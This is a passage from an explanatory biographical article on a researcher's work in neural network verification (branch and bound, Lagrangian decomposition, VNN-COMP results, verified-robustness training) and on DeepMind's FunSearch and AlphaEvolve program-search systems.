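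The main test used a digit classifier with 4,804 units and a smaller version with 1,226 ReLUs. Bunel and colleagues varied the permitted change to each pixel to get 1,000 properties for the first network and 1,200 for the second. They first tried easy properties with a limit of 100 seconds. Reluplex and Planet solved none of these, and BaBSB solved only some.

On the full set, with a one-hour limit, BaBSR did best overall against a mixed-integer program and ERAN, a verifier from ETH Zurich. It clearly beat the mixed-integer program on the larger network, but on the smaller one the mixed-integer program was slightly better for the hardest properties. Bunel and colleagues suspect that the estimates become unreliable after many splits.

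They also built 81 artificial problems in which the units of a layer are strongly correlated. The mixed-integer program did best on these, and BaBSR was among the worst of the methods that split ReLUs. BaBSR's score assumes that splitting one ReLU leaves the others unchanged, which is far from true when the units are strongly correlated.

### Bounds by Lagrangian decomposition

By this point, the linear programs had become the bottleneck. Each one took seconds to solve on the larger digit network, and branch and bound requires solving a new one for every part. De Palma and colleagues replaced the general-purpose solver with a method designed for neural networks, Lagrangian decomposition.

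The method splits the relaxed problem into layers and gives neighbouring layers separate copies of the values they share. Because the copies could differ, it adds a term ρ(z_B − z_A) to the objective for each shared value, where z_A is the copy in the earlier layer, z_B is the copy in the later one, and ρ is a multiplier. The term is zero when the copies are equal, so every solution of the relaxed problem is still allowed and has the same objective value. The minimum with separate copies is therefore a lower bound on the relaxed problem's minimum for any choice of multipliers, and the algorithm adjusts the multipliers to raise this bound.

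In the one-input example, the first layer computes *x* and −*x*, and the second applies the triangle relaxation to them. If both Lagrange multipliers are 0, the second layer sets both of its copies to 1, and the bound is −0.5. If both are 1/2, the first layer's multiplier terms cancel, because *x*/2 − *x*/2 is 0. In the second layer, the multiplier terms exactly offset any gain from larger copies, so the bound is 0.5, the best that the triangle relaxation can give.

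The tree method that Kumar and Torr extended in 2008 also solves simple pieces separately and then makes them agree. In the verification algorithm, solving the pieces takes mostly the same operations as running the network, which suits graphics processors (GPUs). One GPU can handle hundreds of linear programs at once. The algorithm can also stop at any time with a valid bound, and when a problem is split, each new part can start from the Lagrange multipliers already found for that problem.

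De Palma and colleagues combined these bounds with a new way to choose ReLUs. It uses a score like BaBSR's to draw up a shortlist, then computes fast bounds for the splits on the list. They called the complete verifier BaDNB and tested it on five image classifiers, with a limit of one hour per property:

| Network | Units | BaDNB | BaBSR with Gurobi | Best competing verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
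| Base | 3,172 | 309 s, 7% unsolved | 1,352 s, 25% | ERAN: 806 s, 5% |
| Wide | 6,244 | 166 s, 4% | 1,237 s, 17% | ERAN: 632 s, 9% |
| Deep | 6,756 | 11 s, 0% | 783 s, 7% | ERAN: 546 s, 0% |
| COLT 2/255 | 16,643 | 211 s, 5% | 1,314 s, 26% | VeriNet: 846 s, 23% |
| COLT 8/255 | 49,411 | 667 s, 14% | 1,461 s, 36% | VeriNet: 1,225 s, 34% |

The times are averages that count every unsolved property as a full hour. BaDNB had the lowest average on all five networks and was about 50 times faster than ERAN on Deep, though ERAN left slightly fewer properties unsolved on Base. The comparison with other groups' verifiers is not entirely fair, because ERAN and VeriNet ran on ordinary processors and had only five minutes per property on the two COLT networks.

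The comparison with BaBSR is more informative because De Palma and colleagues changed one component at a time. On Deep, replacing Gurobi with the new bounds reduced the average time from 783 to 207 seconds. In a separate experiment that already used those bounds, the new way of choosing ReLUs reduced the average from 234 to 32 seconds. The faster bounds contributed to this second reduction too, because the shortlist of ReLUs depends on them.

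### What verifiers can handle in 2026

In 2017 and 2020, Bunel and colleagues wrote that verification methods were far from scaling to realistic networks. The annual VNN-COMP competition shows the field's progress since then. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 25 sets of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports 13 verifiers and 30 sets.

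The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. It proved 1,982 properties and found counterexamples to 1,182. Like BaDNB, it runs branch and bound on a GPU, and its developers cite the 2017 paper for that part of the method. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Two researchers at Stony Brook University created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool.

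The competition still includes the aircraft networks from 2017, with a limit of 116 seconds per property instead of two hours. The problem sets also include a much larger network, with 138 million parameters. But size is a poor guide to difficulty. Another set has networks with up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs, which makes splitting the inputs easy.

The 94% also includes many easy problems. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic verifier, settled 1,551 of the problems by searching for counterexamples and computing bounds, without any branching. Nearly a third of the main track, 1,080 problems, comes from a single set about text, whose networks have only 128 ReLUs each. A language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the proof covers only the small classifier that takes those numbers as input, not the much larger language model.

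The best verifier still cannot settle some properties of image classifiers. The competition's hardest new set uses six networks trained with a method that Kumar helped to develop after his early verification work. Before the competition, the set's proposer ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 properties of each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per property. It could neither prove nor disprove 5% of the properties overall and 14% for one network. That network classifies 85.37% of its test images correctly, but the verifier could prove that the classification stays correct under every permitted change for only 60.28%.

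Verifiers also produce errors. Ladner and colleagues counted one incorrect result or missing counterexample for α,β-CROWN and 94 for NeuralSAT, which came fourth. In the long term, the organisers aim to require a proof with every claim that a property holds.

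## Research at Google DeepMind and present role

Kumar had joined Google DeepMind, Google's AI research laboratory, by December 2023, when *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) appeared. He co-wrote the paper with eleven others. It lists affiliations in London, Wisconsin and Lyon but none at Oxford.

He may have moved earlier. *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, 2023) lists DeepMind as his only affiliation. The paper first appeared in May 2023, but the version with this affiliation cites work from 2024, so the affiliation may be a later update. Neither paper states his job title or starting date. ELLIS Oxford still lists him as an associate professor, but its page is undated, so it doesn't establish whether he held both posts at once.

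In May 2025, *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) listed Google DeepMind as the affiliation of all 18 authors, including Kumar. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an article of 7 May 2026, names him among the system's developers, again without a job title. The article is weaker evidence of his present job, because it repeats the paper's 18 names and would probably include him even if he had left. Other researchers have left DeepMind. Dina (2026), in *DeepMind alumni raise $40M for algorithm-hunting startup Hiverge*, reports that the startup's founders built two of DeepMind's earlier systems for discovering algorithms.

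### Training networks that are easier to verify

At DeepMind, Kumar continued to work on verification with Rudy Bunel, who had also moved there, and with Krishnamurthy Dvijotham and Robert Stanforth. *Expressive Losses* changes how networks are trained so that a verifier can prove more about them, whereas the earlier papers used branch and bound to prove properties of networks after training. Its first author, Alessandro De Palma, did most of his work on it at Imperial College London and some at Oxford.

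Ideally, training would minimise the worst-case loss, the largest loss that any permitted change to an image can cause. Computing it exactly is as hard as verification, so researchers use substitutes. One is the loss on an adversarial example, which is never higher than the worst case. Networks trained on this loss tend to resist attacks, but their resistance is hard to verify. Another is an upper bound on the worst-case loss, computed with interval arithmetic. Training on this bound produces networks that are easy to verify but less accurate on ordinary images.

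De Palma and colleagues mixed the two, using a number α between 0 and 1. The simplest of their losses, MTL-IBP, is

L = (1 − α) L_attack + α L_interval

If the attack gives a loss of 0.5 and interval arithmetic gives 2, then α = 0.5 makes the training loss 1.25. Exp-IBP instead averages the logarithms of the losses, which gives a loss of 1 in this example. CC-IBP averages the network's outputs before computing the loss. All three are "expressive", which means the loss rises continuously from the attack's value to the interval value as α goes from 0 to 1.

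For each task, the table compares the new method with the earlier method that had the highest proved accuracy. Proved accuracy is the share of test images that the network provably classifies correctly under every permitted change.

| Images and permitted change | New method | Accuracy, ordinary and proved | Earlier method | Accuracy, ordinary and proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CC-IBP | 80.09%, 63.78% | SABR | 79.89%, 63.28% |
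| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | MTL-IBP | 53.35%, 35.44% | SortNet | 54.84%, 40.39% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CC-IBP | 38.61%, 26.39% | STAPS | 28.98%, 22.16% |
| ImageNet at 64×64 pixels, 1/255 | Exp-IBP | 22.73%, 13.30% | SortNet | 14.79%, 9.54% |

The gains are large on the two harder datasets. On CIFAR-10, they are tiny with small changes, and SortNet, which uses a specialised network design, remains better with larger ones. De Palma and colleagues chose their settings on the test images, as others in the field do, so all these figures are probably somewhat optimistic.

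Much of the improvement seems to come from careful tuning. SABR is also expressive, and when De Palma and colleagues tuned it themselves on the two harder datasets, it performed nearly as well as the new losses. They say this supports their view that being able to adjust α matters more than the exact formula.

They also tested the common assumption that a training loss closer to the true worst case gives a better network. To estimate the worst case, they ran branch and bound for 15 seconds on each difference between two labels' scores. The best network for changes of 2/255 came from a loss that overestimated the worst case, and the best for 8/255 came from one that underestimated it.

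### FunSearch: a language model and an evaluator

FunSearch, the system that Romera-Paredes and colleagues introduced, looks for computer programs that solve a mathematical problem. A large language model writes the programs, and an evaluator program automatically scores them and selects which to keep. Kumar had worked on improving programs before. In 2017 he and four coauthors, including Bunel, Kohli and Torr, published a method that learned which small edits to try to make a program faster.

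The main test was the cap set problem. A cap set is a set of vectors with entries 0, 1 or 2 in which no three different vectors add up to zero modulo 3, where 3 counts as 0. The problem is to find the largest one. In two dimensions, (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) form a cap set because the four possible triples add up to (2,2), (2,1), (1,2) and (1,1), none of which is zero. Including any of the other five vectors would create a triple that adds up to zero, as (2,2) would with (0,0) and (1,1).

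For this problem, a fixed part of the program starts with an empty set and keeps adding the vector with the highest priority that doesn't complete a forbidden triple. FunSearch rewrites only the function that assigns the priorities. It works as follows:

1. The user supplies the evaluator, the fixed part of the program and a simple first version of the function.
2. FunSearch picks two earlier versions, favouring high scores and short code, and puts them in a prompt in order of score.
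3. The language model writes the next version.
4. The evaluator runs the new program. It discards the program if it breaks the rules or takes too long, and otherwise stores it with its score.
5. FunSearch returns to step 2 with the enlarged collection.

The collection is divided into groups, called islands, that evolve independently. Every four hours, FunSearch empties the worse half of the islands and restarts each one with a top program from a surviving island. This keeps the search from settling too early on one idea, much as the random restarts did in Kumar's Stanford experiments.

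If the first version gives every vector the same priority, and ties go to the vector that comes first in numerical order, the program builds the four-vector set above in two dimensions and the 256 vectors that contain only 0s and 1s in eight dimensions. FunSearch's best function produces 512 vectors in eight dimensions, more than any cap set previously known in that dimension. The search was unreliable, with only 4 of 140 runs reaching 512, and experiments typically used about a million samples from the language model.

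The evaluator's check proves that the largest cap set in eight dimensions has at least 512 vectors, but it doesn't show that 513 is impossible. In two dimensions, a computer could rule out a larger set by checking all 126 ways to choose five of the nine vectors. In eight dimensions, there are around 3^1600 possibilities. Mathematicians know the exact maximum only up to six dimensions.

Mathematicians also study how fast cap sets can grow with the dimension *n*. They measure this by the *n*th root of the set's size, which is 2 for the four-vector set and about 2.18 for the set of 512. The capacity is the smallest number that these roots never exceed. It was already known to be at least 2.2180, so the new set did not improve this bound.

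FunSearch also improved the figure by finding rules for combining small cap sets into very large ones. The first of these rules raised it to 2.2184. Romera-Paredes and colleagues then read the program and noticed a symmetry in how it treated the coordinates. They restricted the search to symmetric solutions and reached 2.2202, still far below the upper limit of 2.756 known at the time.

An evaluator gives weaker evidence when the program has to work on new inputs. In online bin packing, items arrive one at a time and the program must put each into a bin, using as few bins as possible. A common rule, best fit, chooses the fullest bin that still has room for the item. FunSearch found rules that choose the fullest bin only when the item would nearly fill it, which avoids leaving gaps too small for any later item. On tests with 100,000 items, its rule used 0.03% more bins than a lower bound on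 the minimum, compared with 3.79% for best fit. The tests included item lists that the search had not used, but good results on them don't guarantee good results for every list.

Kumar is the fifth author, which does not by itself show which part of the work was his.

### What AlphaEvolve changed

AlphaEvolve, DeepMind's successor to FunSearch, uses the same loop on larger programs. FunSearch evolved a single Python function of up to about 20 lines, while AlphaEvolve can change hundreds of lines across a whole file, in any programming language. Evaluations can take hours on many machines instead of 20 minutes on one processor, and the system can optimize for several scores at once. It uses stronger language models, at first Gemini 2.0 Flash and Pro, and needs thousands of samples instead of millions. Novikov and colleagues tested the system with different parts removed and got worse results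 each time, including when they always gave the model the same starting program.

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices that uses 48 multiplications of numbers and works for complex numbers. The ordinary method uses 64. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8. A 4×4 matrix is a 2×2 arrangement of 2×2 blocks, so applying Strassen's method twice takes 7 × 7 = 49.

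Saving one multiplication matters because the method can be repeated on the blocks of larger matrices. For matrices with 1,024 rows and columns, applying it at five levels of blocks takes 48^5 multiplications, about 255 million. Strassen's method takes 49^5, about 282 million, so the saving grows to nearly 10%.

AlphaEvolve started from a standard search program and improved it through 15 rounds of changes. These included random noise and a penalty that pushes the numbers towards whole and half values. The improved program then found the method with 48 products. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) counts 54 matrix sizes in the tests, of which AlphaEvolve improved the record for 14 and matched it for 38.

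In this case, checking a single candidate does prove that it works for all inputs. Each product multiplies a weighted sum of entries from one matrix by a weighted sum from the other. Expanding the products gives 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 coefficients, one for each pair of input entries and each output entry. If all the coefficients are exactly right, the method works for every pair of matrices. The evaluator rounds the numbers to whole or half values so that the check is exact. As with cap sets, the check does not show that 47 multiplications are impossible.

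### Was the 48-multiplication method new?

*AlphaEvolve* (2025), Google DeepMind's announcement of the system, describes Strassen's algorithm as the best previously known "in this setting". The qualification matters because algorithms with fewer than 49 multiplications already existed. Novikov and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote but say that those algorithms cannot be applied recursively to larger matrices. For example, an algorithm may save work by assuming that *ab* equals *ba*, which is true of numbers but generally false when *a* and *b* are blocks of a larger matrix.

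The claim also excludes arithmetic with only 0 and 1, for which DeepMind's earlier system AlphaTensor had already found a method using 47 multiplications. The claim of novelty is correct within those limits.

*A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025), which appeared in June, a month after the announcement, showed that the complex numbers were unnecessary. A version from September 2026, in *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (2026), works in any number system that allows division by 2. It uses 48 multiplications and 204 other operations, such as additions. These other operations also take time, so the number of multiplications alone does not determine how fast a program runs.

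### Kumar's part and later uses

The contribution statement in the AlphaEvolve paper lists Kumar only as one of the twelve people who wrote the paper. Alexander Novikov and Matej Balog designed the first version of the system, and Marvin Eisenberger and Emilien Dupont used it to find the matrix methods, with input from Francisco Ruiz. Google DeepMind's announcement credits all 18 authors with developing AlphaEvolve, but the more detailed contribution statement does not credit Kumar with the design or the matrix result.

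Kohli, who had been a doctoral student alongside Kumar, supervised the research programme. According to Google Research's *Pushmeet Kohli*, he founded and leads DeepMind's AI for Science and Strategic Initiatives Unit and is chief scientist of Google Cloud. Sebastian Nowozin, a co-author of Kumar's from the Paris years, advised on several parts of the project.

Google was already using AlphaEvolve's programs when it announced the system. One helps assign jobs to machines in its data centres and recovers 0.7% of the company's computing capacity on average. It only ranks machines that the existing software has found suitable, so a bad ranking can waste capacity but can't send a job to a machine unable to run it.

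Another result made an important calculation in language models 32% faster. During the search, the evaluator compared each new version's output with the original's on random inputs. Because this could miss errors on other inputs, human experts then confirmed that the final code was correct for all possible inputs.

By May 2026, the uses had spread well beyond Google's own computers. Google DeepMind reports these among others:

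- **DNA sequencing:** 30% fewer errors in detecting genetic variants, after improvements to a program that corrects sequencing data
- **Electricity grids:** a neural network that finds workable solutions to a power-flow problem in over 88% of cases, up from 14%
- **Quantum computing:** circuits for simulating molecules with a tenth of the error of earlier ones
- **Delivery routes:** a 10.4% improvement for the company FM Logistic, saving over 15,000 kilometres a year

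Novikov and colleagues say AlphaEvolve's main limitation is that it needs an automatic evaluator, since people still have to carry out many experiments in the natural sciences. DeepMind has begun to combine AI agents with formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check that a program is correct. *Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification* (Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush, 2026) applies this approach to algorithms for modelling fusion energy, chemistry and enzymes. Sergey Shirobokov also worked on AlphaEvolve, but Kumar is not an author of the new paper.
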